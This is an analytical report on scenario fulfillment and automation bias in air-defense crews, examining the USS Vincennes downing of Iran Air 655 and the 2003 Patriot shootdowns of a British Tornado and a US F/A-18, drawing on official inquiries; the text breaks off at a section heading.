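# Scenario fulfillment when AI decision aids and human crews share the same expectation

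## What is scenario fulfillment, and what does it mean for a machine to share an expectation?

Scenario fulfillment is the unconscious distortion or selection of data to fit a situation a person already expects. The phrase appears in the US military inquiry into the loss of Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with about 290 people aboard. The Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot it down over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, after the crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Air-defense crews work with the output of computers that track, label and rank what the radar detects, rather than raw signals, and some newer software has learned its labels from examples. When a crew expects an attack that is not coming, the software may draw their attention back to the evidence. It may also be biased toward the same conclusion, which makes the crew's mistake look like a confirmed fact.

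The investigators used the term "scenario fulfillment" because the ship's data tapes showed the aircraft climbing steadily, while several crew members remembered it descending. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, asked for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who arrived after the formal hearing had closed. Fogarty drew on their analysis in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), where he wrote that one console operator appeared to have distorted the flow of data in "an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". General George Crist, who endorsed the findings, quoted an explanation that under stress "the mind may reject incongruent data".

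This diagnosis was tentative and made after the fact. Fogarty also allowed that the operator might have swapped the range and altitude figures on the display, or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. Still, scenario fulfillment is a more specific idea than bias, because it means that someone has a correct figure available and sincerely reports a different one.

### From detection to firing

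An air-defense engagement has six steps: detect, track, identify, warn, decide and fire. On the Vincennes in 1988, people and machines divided these steps between them. The crew viewed sensor data and decided on engagements in the ship's combat information center (CIC). Their main tool was Aegis, the Navy's system of radar, computers and missiles.

The machine does almost all of the detection and tracking. The radar picks up an object, and within seconds the computer opens a track, a numbered running record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. Operators select a track to read those figures on their consoles, and a data link sends the track to other ships.

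Aegis and its operators shared the work of identification. The system queried the transponders of tracks more than five miles out once a minute and applied rules that officers had switched on beforehand. One rule put the label "assumed enemy" on distant, unidentified aircraft flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 to 2,200 knots. No rule identified an aircraft's type. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff stressed in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do so, and that people still had to make that judgment. Operators based it on transponder codes, flight behavior, airline schedules and intelligence, and announced it over an internal voice circuit. One of them could also type a label of up to 24 characters onto a track, and the label then appeared on the large screens in front of the captain.

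The crew gave voice warnings on a military and an international distress frequency. The captain relied on an air-warfare officer to condense the operators' reports into a recommendation. The rules of engagement required positive identification before a ship fired, unless an aircraft showed hostile intent or committed a hostile act. To fire, the captain turned a key, an officer selected the missile, an operator authorized the launch, and the computer managed the radar that guided the missile. On 3 July the crew had about seven minutes between first detecting the aircraft and deciding to fire.

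How the work is divided between human and machine depends on the system's setting. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Aegis with Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile system, and finds nearly the same range of settings in both. At the lowest setting, a person evaluates each track and assigns its identity. At the next, the system assigns identities from location, speed, transponder replies and other signals. At a higher setting, it picks out threatening targets and notifies a person to engage them. At the highest, it fires on anything that meets preset conditions unless someone stops it. In this report, a decision aid is a system that labels, ranks or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. The highest setting falls outside that definition, though lower settings can work almost the same way in practice if the operator approves whatever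 appears.

### What a transponder reply proves

Much of the identification step rests on IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The queries come in several modes. Modes 1 and 2 are military. Mode 3, known to civil controllers as Mode A, carries a code that air traffic control assigns to airliners and military aircraft alike, and Mode C adds altitude. Modes 4 and 5 are military and encrypted. (The 1988 investigators wrote these in Roman numerals, so that their "Mode II" is Mode 2.)

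Despite its name, identification friend or foe (IFF) can identify only friends. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1993) makes this point about all question-and-answer systems, and GAO, the congressional audit office, added that the friend must carry compatible equipment. A valid encrypted reply is therefore strong evidence of a friend, but silence could mean an enemy, a friend with a broken transponder, or an airliner without military equipment to answer. Replies in the unencrypted modes are weak evidence either way. Fogarty called Mode 3 the least reliable, because every aircraft can transmit it, and US forces had seen Iranian military aircraft use Modes 1, 2 and 3 and at times follow commercial air routes.

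Later equipment narrows the gap for friendly forces but not for airliners. Mode 5 includes a last query before weapons release, which a friendly transponder answers even when it is on standby. According to *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a fiscal-2014 review by DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, both Patriot and Aegis still needed to improve their use of that query after a large exercise in June 2013.

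So the crew has to interpret silence based on what they think is out there. The relevant quantity is the base rate, which is how often a kind of contact is in fact hostile, before considering any evidence about the particular contact. The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned that where American forces dominate the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, so failure to answer probably doesn't justify firing. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, first advises sending aircraft to look at the silent contact. If time is short, however, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

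Base rates also depend on which contacts one counts. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the Oman control center in a single week of July 1988. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region issued 150 radio challenges, of which 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A watch team that learned from the traffic as a whole would expect an airliner. One that learned from the contacts it had challenged would expect a warplane, and would have honest experience to point to. (Neither count gives the rate of actual attacks, which was lower than the rate of military flights.)

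### Four errors with similar names

Scenario fulfillment overlaps with confirmation bias, the habit of seeking or weighting evidence in favor of what one already believes, but it can also involve misreading or misreporting the data. An officer who suspects that an aircraft is a fighter, asks about its likely weapons and never asks for the airline timetable shows confirmation bias, even if every answer is accurate. An operator who looks at a rising altitude and calls out a falling one shows scenario fulfillment. Writers often treat scenario fulfillment as a variety of confirmation bias. Undated lecture slides from TU Delft, for instance, list it under confirmation bias in the search for information.

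The distinction matters for choosing a remedy. Asking the officer what else the contact could be might help, but the operator would answer the same question from a false reading, so someone else has to look at the number. Professional training does not reliably remove the milder habit of seeking confirming information. Neal, MacLean and colleagues (2024) found it among psychologists in *Confirmatory information seeking is robust in psychologists' diagnostic reasoning*.

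Two further errors concern the machine. Automation bias means following automated advice, or relying on the absence of an alert, against other available evidence. An operator who reports a track as hostile because the console labels it so, despite its civil code and steady climb, makes an error of commission. An operator who ignores a plainly closing contact because no alarm has sounded makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that a person should have followed, as when a crew dismisses a correct alarm after a week of false ones.

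Kahn and colleagues present the Vincennes as a case of bias against automation, and write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. This is hard to reconcile with the chairman's statement that Aegis did not identify aircraft types. The computers held the correct altitude and transponder code, but that is different from advising the crew that the contact was an airliner. Algorithm aversion involves rejecting a machine's advice, whereas a person can misread figures that a machine only displays without distrusting the machine.

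### When crew and machine lean the same way

"Shared expectation" is shorthand for a crew and its machine both being biased toward the same answer before anyone weighs the evidence in the case. The machine has no expectations in the psychological sense, but its bias may lie in a threshold, a default label or the examples that engineers used to train it. In 1988 a standing order told US ships in the Gulf to identify every track originating in Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". An operator on the Vincennes applied that label by hand, but a programmer could as easily have written it into the software. Crist later directed that the order be corrected.

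A crew can also enter its own belief into the machine. Once an operator types "F-14" onto a track, everybody who looks at the large screen sees that label, and a newcomer has no easy way to tell whether it came from an operator's opinion or a sensor reading. Crist wrote that the entry helped to form "a positive, authoritative identification".

Suppose an airliner is climbing toward a ship and does not answer the radio. The crew and the machine may each tend to classify it as a threat or not, which gives four cases.

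| | Machine leans toward "threat" | Machine does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Crew expects a threat** | The label matches the belief, and nothing prompts a check. | The display conflicts with the belief. The crew looks again or dismisses the machine. |
| **Crew does not** | An unexpected alarm. The crew looks again or gives in to the label. | Everyone treats the contact as harmless, correctly here. |

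In the two mixed cases, the disagreement gives the crew an automatic warning. They may handle it badly, through algorithm aversion in the upper right or automation bias in the lower left, but they have a reason to look at the track again. When the crew and the machine both lean toward a threat, the crew has no such reason. The machine's output is then congruent advice, meaning advice that matches what the person had already concluded, whether right or wrong. A busy crew is likely to take it as a second opinion and spend the remaining seconds on something else.

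The lower-right case is also silent, and it could be just as deadly if the aircraft were a real attacker instead of an airliner. But a crew that has not fired keeps receiving evidence, and an attacker will sooner or later do something an airliner would not. A crew that expects an attack can read the airliner's silence and steady approach as further signs of one, and once it fires, it stops receiving evidence. The Vincennes reported that it had shot down an F-14. Nearly eight hours after the missiles struck, a task force message still described a probable F-14, while noting that Iran Air 655 was overdue at Dubai.

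A shared expectation can be right. If the contact is an attacker, a crew and a machine that both lean toward "threat" will save time when time matters most. But it is dangerous to treat their agreement as new evidence when both may have taken that lean from the same intelligence warning. How much their agreement is worth depends on how correlated their errors are, that is, how much more often they err on the same cases than they would by chance.

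### Written rules and learned patterns

Aegis and Patriot, in the forms discussed so far, are rule-based. Engineers and officers write the conditions and the computer applies them, so people can find any bias in the system by reading its rules. Anyone with access to the high-speed rule on the Vincennes could see that an airliner at about 380 knots would never trigger it, and an officer who disliked the rule could switch it off. But the rule may still be a poor one, and a crew in the middle of an engagement has no time to check the settings.

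Engineers train a machine-learned aid on labeled images or tracks, using a procedure that adjusts the program's numerical weights until its outputs match the labels. Its bias therefore depends on which examples the engineers had and who labeled them. A classifier trained on the 150 contacts that US ships challenged in the Gulf would have had a built-in assumption that five aircraft in six were Iranian military. With training on the Oman center's traffic, the assumption would have been that airliners were common. Neither assumption would appear in the code, but testers could look for it by running the program on cases where they knew the answer.

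Language models, which generate text in reply to a written prompt, are also machine-learned, and their answers depend on the wording of the question too. An officer who types "When will the hostile aircraft be in range?" has already identified the aircraft as hostile. If the model answers with a time without questioning the identification, the officer may believe that the system assessed the contact.

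Most of the shootdowns that investigators have examined involved rule-based systems, so we can only infer what those cases imply for learned aids and language models. The lessons about human operators probably still apply, because a label on a screen puts much the same pressure on a hurried operator whatever produced it. The lessons about the machines apply less well. After a rule-based system fails, investigators can compare the recorded data with the written rule and identify which condition the track met. With a learned aid, they may have the data and the output and still be unable to explain why one led to the other.

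## What happened aboard the USS Vincennes, and what part did its computers play?

The Vincennes case is unusually easy to check because the ship's computers recorded the aircraft's path and many of the buttons that operators pressed. Analysts at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the data from the ship's tapes, and Fogarty's team combined it with the crew's testimony to build the minute-by-minute chronology in the US Department of Defense report. But the tapes did not record the crew's internal voice circuits, as Roberts noted in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (1992), and the analysts could not recover the console actions of the captain and his two senior advisers. The tapes therefore cannot show who first said the aircraft was descending, or whether the captain ever called up its altitude.

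### What the crew expected

On 25 June 1988 Iran moved at least one F-14, possibly three, to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield on the Strait of Hormuz. F-14s flew a patrol from there every day until 2 July, when another American ship had to warn one away. Intelligence messages predicted that Iran would retaliate for recent Iraqi victories, and warned of an unusual attack over the July 4 weekend. Iranian F-4 fighters had already taken off from Bandar Abbas in April, during a sea battle in the same waters, and in May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark, which had not fired on it.

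On 3 July the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats that had fired on its helicopter. The cruiser and a nearby frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, began shelling the boats at 06:43 Greenwich time, and the airliner took off four minutes later. At 06:50 one of the cruiser's guns jammed, and an officer turned the ship sharply at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear. Books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information center (CIC). Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, considered the boats the more immediate danger and kept his own display on them.

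An aircraft that left that airfield during that battle and headed for the ship fitted the April precedent closely. The crew's instructions also made the belief hard to give up, because even normal behavior did not rule out an attack. The briefing for newly arrived ships told crews to worry about aircraft departing from the normal commercial pattern. But a supplement to the rules of engagement warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft "operating in a 'normal' manner up to the point of attack".

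Altitude was the one kind of evidence that still counted. Fogarty called it "one of the most useful indicators" that an aircraft had no hostile intent, and thought that crews would probably not treat anything above 25,000 feet as a threat. The airliner was on a short flight to Dubai and was cleared only to 14,000 feet, so it would never get that high. The best sign that it was not hostile was that it kept climbing.

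### How the airliner became an F-14

The ship's radar picked up Flight 655 over the runway at 06:47 UTC, at a range of 47 nautical miles. The radar could not show the aircraft's size. An operator gave the aircraft the standard label, "unknown assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, which listed the flight for 9:50 local time. The flight had left at 10:17, so no scheduled departure matched.

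The supervisor could also query transponders by hand, using a unit separate from Aegis's automatic queries. This unit had a "range gate", a window that admitted replies from only one stretch of airspace. The gate did not follow the selected track, so the operator had to keep moving it. According to the analysts, the supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved toward the ship while the gate stayed near the airfield. A reply from any transponder at the airfield would then appear on the unit while the supervisor was looking at the airliner's track.

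A Mode 2 reply, code 1100, did appear once. Intelligence reports had linked that military code to Iranian F-14s. Fogarty had no doubt that the supervisor had attached the reply to the wrong aircraft. The airliner sent only Mode 3, code 6760, from takeoff to impact, and its manufacturer had never delivered an Airbus with Mode 2 equipment. The source of the reply is less certain. Fogarty wrote that it could have come from an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport on the ground, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface. Crist called this plausible, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a possibility.

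At 06:50 the supervisor announced a possible F-14 on an internal circuit that much of the CIC could hear. Several people believed they had already heard a report from the ship's signals-intelligence room that F-14s were taking off. The operator there denied making such a report. Fogarty thought the first alert probably had come from that room, but added that it hardly mattered, since the crew believed it had.

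The computers contributed to this mistake, but the supervisor made it by combining a stray code with an intelligence report. The ship had two IFF readouts, and neither classified the aircraft as a fighter. The automatic one tied each reply to a track and showed only the civil code. The manual one displayed a genuine reply without indicating that it came from somewhere else. The tactical information coordinator, who kept the air picture for the command team, testified that they queried the aircraft again after the announcement and received only Mode 3. This was good evidence against the F-14 identification, but the coordinator still reported the track to other ships as an F-14, and another operator typed the label that appeared on the large screens.

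The label then affected how the crew questioned the aircraft. On the military distress frequency, they addressed it as "Iranian fighter" and later "Iranian F-14". Five of the nine warnings went out on that frequency, although the arrival briefing had said that commercial aircraft would not answer there. The other four went out on the civil distress frequency, addressed to an "unidentified" or "unknown" aircraft at a given course and speed. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not monitoring the civil frequency because he was climbing after takeoff and talking to air traffic control. Rogers later listed the aircraft's failure to answer among his reasons for firing.

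### Climbing on the tapes, descending in the reports

At 06:51 the air-warfare officer told the task force commander that an Iranian F-14 was 28 miles away and that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned. The commander agreed, but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. His staff had no live data link and could not check the identification.

When the aircraft was 20 miles away, Rogers held fire, according to Crist because the ship had detected no radar emissions from it to match the report of a fighter. Fogarty found that the figures reaching Rogers were correct until about 06:53:45, when the aircraft was roughly 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was losing altitude. Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later, and the first hit the aircraft at 06:54:43, eight miles from the ship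 and at 13,500 feet.

The message that the Vincennes sent afterward gives the crew's version. The tapes give a different one for the moment of launch.

| | The ship's message | The ship's tapes |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet, descending | 12,950 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Transponder | Mode 2, code 1100; Mode 3, code 6675 | Mode 3, code 6760 only |
| Course | 185 degrees | About 211 degrees |

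The aircraft's true speed would not have shown whether it was an F-14 or an airliner, because Iranian F-14s patrolled at 350 to 400 knots and an Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370. Whether it was climbing or descending was a better clue to the pilot's intentions.

Fogarty traced one of these figures to a later moment. An air controller supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, but the tapes show that altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreckage was falling. Other people also remembered the number from earlier moments. An operator who placed it before the launch told investigators, "That, I haven't been able to get out of my mind." Another crew member remembered hearing it after the shot. Part of the remembered descent may therefore be the real fall of the destroyed airliner, which people remembered as happening a minute or so earlier. Such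 a memory error could not have caused the firing. But it doesn't explain away the coordinator's calls, because Rogers and the air-warfare officer both testified that they had acted on reports of a descent.

Several other crew members agreed that the aircraft had been descending, but they may have been relying on the coordinator's one mistaken reading. Crowe wrote that three watchstanders supported the coordinator's belief, but "it is not clear that they had arrived at that conclusion independently". The coordinator was calling out ranges and altitudes at every gap in the conversation, and was shouting by the end. One person who reported a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet said that he had heard about it and that his own console had no altitude readout.

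The crew could also hear correct altitudes. The operators who broadcast the warnings read out the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000, and each figure matched the computers. No one seems to have remarked on the sequence. The displays made it easy to miss because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude, which both Fogarty and Crowe wanted the Navy to fix. To see a climb, someone had to read a number on a small console display, remember it, and read it again. The air-warfare officer's screen also showed the 20-mile-wide airway as a single line. The airliner was about three miles from the center of the airway and well inside it, but Rogers counted its distance from the centerline against it.

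The air-warfare officer had such a console display in front of him but did not check it. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". He had worked with the operators and thought them reliable. Crowe considered this kind of trust necessary in combat, since no captain can recheck every number. Crist was more critical, because a glance at the display would have shown the altitude rising.

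The ship had also lost a second check on altitude reports. For the Gulf deployment, Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer to a seat beside him, which left a less experienced officer to run the ship's own air-defense team. He had not finished qualifying for the post and had trouble with his console in the last minute, so he was in no position to question the reports. The tapes show him pressing "engage" several times while the system kept prompting him to select a weapon.

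### The officers who saw something else

One officer in the CIC did read the climb correctly. At about 06:51 he saw the aircraft rising slowly through 8,000 or 9,000 feet, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR" (commercial air) to Rogers and the air-warfare officer. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard, although people often describe the warning as ignored. The chronology shows no one taking on the job of checking it, and the "F-14" label stayed on the screen.

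The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, was following the same aircraft. Two of its crew judged from the altitude and civil code that this was the regular airline run, which sailors called the "Haj flight". They said they had told their tactical action officer, who directed the ship's weapons, but that officer did not remember it. Another witness recalled shouting in the frigate's CIC about a commercial aircraft. The captain of the Sides noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

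The Sides is a weak control group for how a crew with the same warnings would act without the distortion, because it was not in a gun battle and the airliner was going to pass it rather than fly over it. Its captain relied partly on that course and partly on his view of what F-14s could do to ships, so he had not necessarily concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. Still, officers on the Sides heard the Vincennes report an F-14, and some of the crew kept reading the altitude and the code for themselves. The chronology lists no message in which the Sides crew told the Vincennes about their doubts.

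### What the computers offered

Fogarty's main finding about the machine, in the US Department of Defense report, was that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone. The system recorded no Mode 2 reply for the track and showed it climbing throughout. The crew's two most damaging beliefs were that the aircraft had sent a Mode 2 reply and that it was descending. The first came from the manual IFF unit and the second from a voice on a headset.

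Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and Fogarty's finding does not show that it had recognized an airliner. People gave the track its only identities, first "unknown assumed enemy" and then "F-14", and no screen showed the captain the word "airliner". None of the ship's automatic alerts went off during the engagement. About a minute after takeoff, the system did designate the track "tactically significant", shortly after the Sides reported over the data link that it had weapons trained on the aircraft.

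Fogarty's "might" therefore seems about right. A captain who read only the computer's figures would have seen an unidentified aircraft coming from a hostile airfield, inside an airway, with a civil code, climbing at an unremarkable speed. That fits an airliner well, but it doesn't rule out a fighter, and the crew had been told that an attacker might look just like this. The computer held data that could have weakened the crew's belief, but it gave them no reason to look at that data.

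### How much did the false descent matter?

Fogarty wrote only that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The two senior officers who endorsed the findings disagreed about whether the distortion had affected the outcome.

Crist thought the report that the aircraft was diving toward the ship had probably influenced Rogers's decision, and wrote that it "may have been pivotal". By Crist's account, Rogers had less than a minute to decide once the aircraft came within about ten miles, and the report was the last thing he heard from his most trusted officer.

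Crowe called the misread altitude the most puzzling mistake of all, but doubted that it was decisive. Only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. An aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. He argued that without the F-14 report, the track would have kept its "assumed hostile" label and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. Crowe blamed six problems that Rogers could neither control nor discount: the surface battle, the military airfield, the closing course, the lack of identifiable emissions, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time.

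All six were true of the actual airliner. If Crowe was right, a crew that read every instrument correctly could still have fired, because its starting assumption was enough and nothing available could overturn it in time. In that case, the accident had more to do with a default label and a short deadline than with distorted perception. I think Crist's version fits the sequence of events better, given the question of what had changed since the 20-mile point.

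Rogers already faced all six problems at that range, and he held fire. When the aircraft was ten miles away, he had little time left, but he had also heard that it was descending.

### Could five people make the same mistake?

Rogers never accepted the psychological diagnosis. Roberts quotes Rogers's 1992 book, *Storm Center*, in which Rogers describes asking a Navy medical team how five people at five consoles could have seen something the data did not support. The team replied that expectation can lead people to misread data, but that it was "highly implausible" for five or more experienced operators to share the same distortion.

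This seems to contradict the medical advice Fogarty had drawn on. The dates suggest that two separate teams were involved, although Roberts treats them as one. Fogarty signed his report on 28 July, while the team that Rogers describes left on 7 August after a three-day visit. Five psychologists who testified to Congress that October for the American Psychological Association took the opposite view, blaming predictable failings of judgment under stress. They had worked from the written reports and not examined the crew.

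The "implausible" argument is sound if five people each misread a display in the same way, but it is much weaker if some of them were repeating what they had heard, as Crowe suspected and as the case of the man without an altitude readout shows. One distorted reading, called out loudly, and memories formed after the shot would produce much the same testimony.

### One track number, two aircraft

In the most detailed rival explanation, the computers were more at fault. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474, while the Sides reported it over the data link as 4131. The cruiser's system matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. At about 06:51 the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 on the link for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman, more than 100 miles to the southeast. Anyone on the Vincennes who still called up 4474 for the airliner would then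 have read the strike aircraft's altitude and speed.

Rogers argued that this had happened, and Dotterway (1992) tested the claim in her master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. She used graphs, correlations and regression to compare the altitudes that witnesses remembered with those on the tapes, and concluded that the pattern supported Rogers. On this account, the second aircraft was an A-6 attack jet from the carrier USS Forrestal that really was descending, and the crew read their displays correctly. If so, stress mattered less than the failure to tell the two aircraft apart.

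Fogarty had ruled out a mix-up on the data link because two aircraft never shared the number 4131. This doesn't rule out the rival theory, which requires only that someone used the old number. That could have happened even if the new number, 4131, was assigned correctly throughout.

The chronology offers some support for the theory. At about 06:52 an operator on the Vincennes called up track number 4474 for five seconds, and the system showed an aircraft flying at 448 knots, very close to the 445 or 450 knots that crew members remembered and far from the airliner's true speed. Two operators also said the descent began at about that time, when the aircraft was 20 to 25 miles away.

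Other details fit this explanation badly. The second aircraft was then at 11,900 feet, not 7,800, and 110 miles away. Anyone who read its record by mistake should have noticed the range, yet the crew's ranges for the airliner were roughly right. The system also dropped 4474 about 40 seconds later, by the time the false altitudes began to reach Rogers. The number could explain an early misreading that started the belief in a descent, but it does not easily explain the coordinator's repeated calls in the last half minute. Because the console records of Rogers and his advisers are missing, nobody can now confirm or exclude another misreading.

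Support for the theory is also narrower than the number of publications suggests. Dotterway's thesis relied partly on interviews with Rogers, and Roberts, who presents the theory sympathetically, supervised it. Roberts herself wrote that "perhaps we shall never know". She also reports a third version, published by the journalists John Barry and Roger Charles in *Newsweek* in 1992. They accepted the diagnosis of scenario fulfillment but blamed an overeager captain and a panicked crew. The decision to hold fire at 20 miles counts against their claim that the captain was overeager.

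### A reasonable story from bad data

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, argues instead in *Sources of Power* (1998) that the crew built a reasonable story from bad data. Someone who believed that the aircraft had sent a military code, matched no scheduled flight, ignored repeated warnings and was diving toward the ship could conclude without any bias that it was attacking. To believe it was an airliner, the crew would have had to explain away each of those points separately.

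In Klein's account, false data produced the crew's mistaken belief, whereas Fogarty's explanation, scenario fulfillment, holds that the belief produced the false data. The evidence allows both, at different moments. The stray Mode 2 reply arrived before most of the crew had settled on an F-14, and their inference from it was sensible. The reports of a descent came three minutes later from a crewman who was already convinced, though his own display showed the aircraft climbing. Klein's account does not explain those reports unless the crewman was reading the wrong track.

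The order affects what a better program could have done. A program that took the Mode 2 reply as a fact about the airliner would probably have reached the crew's conclusion for the same reason they did. If it had instead used only the track's own record, it would have found neither a military code nor a descent, and it could have shown Rogers that the aircraft was still climbing while the people he trusted were telling him it was descending.

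## What happens when the machine reports the threat the crew expects?

On the Vincennes, the computer's record contradicted the crew's belief. But in two shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot crews were on guard against missiles, and the system's main display showed an incoming missile each time. The aircraft were actually a British Tornado, shot down on 22 March, and a US Navy F/A-18, shot down on 2 April. In January 2020, an Iranian crew near Tehran fired on a Ukrainian airliner that their display showed in the wrong part of the sky.

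### How a descending Tornado became a missile

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a track heading straight toward them appeared with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions. The track gave no IFF reply, and the crew fired in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed.

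Patriot's computer had assigned the symbol. It compares a track's features, including its flight profile and the lack of an IFF reply, with stored criteria. Those criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet starting its descent toward the airfield met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria are less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile, which suits a system that the Army might send anywhere, but they were dangerous in Kuwait because friendly jets had to descend past the batteries to land.

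The crew probably also gave the missing IFF reply too much weight. They may have seen it as a second reason to fire, but the computer had already used it to classify the track.

The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The encrypted Mode 4 had passed a ground check, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. A Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. But if the power failure disabled the whole IFF set, the Tornado would not have answered Mode 1 queries either.

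The crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They also had no data link to show them the wider air picture. The board thought a data link would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their exercises had focused on generic threats rather than false alarms. Waiting was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been aimed at them.

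US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower explanation. It found that the failed transponder caused the misidentification and that the crew had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria. Both governments had a stake in the explanation, because the transponder was on a British aircraft and the Patriot was an American system. The board's account is more convincing, because a broken transponder only leaves an aircraft unidentified, and the Patriot still needed a classification rule to label this one a missile.

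The board had statements from American witnesses, but the published summary quotes none of them. It shows what the crew's training and rules encouraged them to believe. It is not known whether any of the crew doubted the symbol during that minute.

### A second look that failed

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot commanders wanted a second look before any launch. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who investigated the shootdowns for the service, writes that the batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still classify targets but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

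On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying back from Baghdad to their carrier, near a chokepoint called the Karbala Gap, when Patriot reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. So the order had the same effect as an order to fire. Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, was killed.

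The published accounts disagree about what the radar had detected. In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference created a false track where there was no missile, and the system had not mislabeled the jet. The PAC-3 interceptor, a new type with its own seeker, searched for a missile at the end of its flight and found the F/A-18 instead. CNA (2018), a research center that works for the Navy, writes that Patriot misclassified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. Central Command's summary also describes operators mistaking the jet for a missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

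The disagreement affects how to judge the operators. CNA faults the person who gave the order for not examining the track's data first. If the system had mislabeled a real jet, the data would probably have shown an aircraft's speed. But if the track was an artifact of interference, its speed might have looked like a missile's, in which case checking it would have made the operator more confident.

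According to Central Command's summary, one battery reported a missile to the command post, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was being targeted. The operators at all three posts became "increasingly confident" that they were seeing the same hostile missile. But the second battery used the same kind of equipment as the first, and the command post also relied on Patriot data. If the same interference or software fault had affected both radars, the second report would not have confirmed the first.

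An E-3C, an Air Force radar plane, had tracked the two jets and reported them as friendly. CNA writes that Patriot was also tracking them, but classified them as unknown and never matched its tracks with the E-3C's. The friendly identification could have stopped the launch, but the system had not linked it to the tracks the Patriot operators were watching.

Robert Riggs's *Blue On Blue* (2004) gives the most detailed account of the battery. Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, and relied on unnamed sources for what happened that night. These sources said the screen showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position. The operators could have pressed a tab to see the track's speed, but the missiles launched before anyone checked.

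According to the same sources, the crew of a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18 change from an unknown aircraft to a ballistic missile on their screen. They received an order to launch, but the officers waited to examine the flight data and never fired. They were farther to the rear and had more time, so the comparison is a little unfair to the crew that did fire. Still, it suggests that a crew could recognize at least one of the two false missiles from the data.

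Nobody can reconstruct the engagement the way investigators reconstructed the Vincennes engagement, because Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working. An Army board still found enough evidence to recommend reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation reflected hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later decided against any disciplinary action.

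### Were the crews expecting an attack, or trusting the machine?

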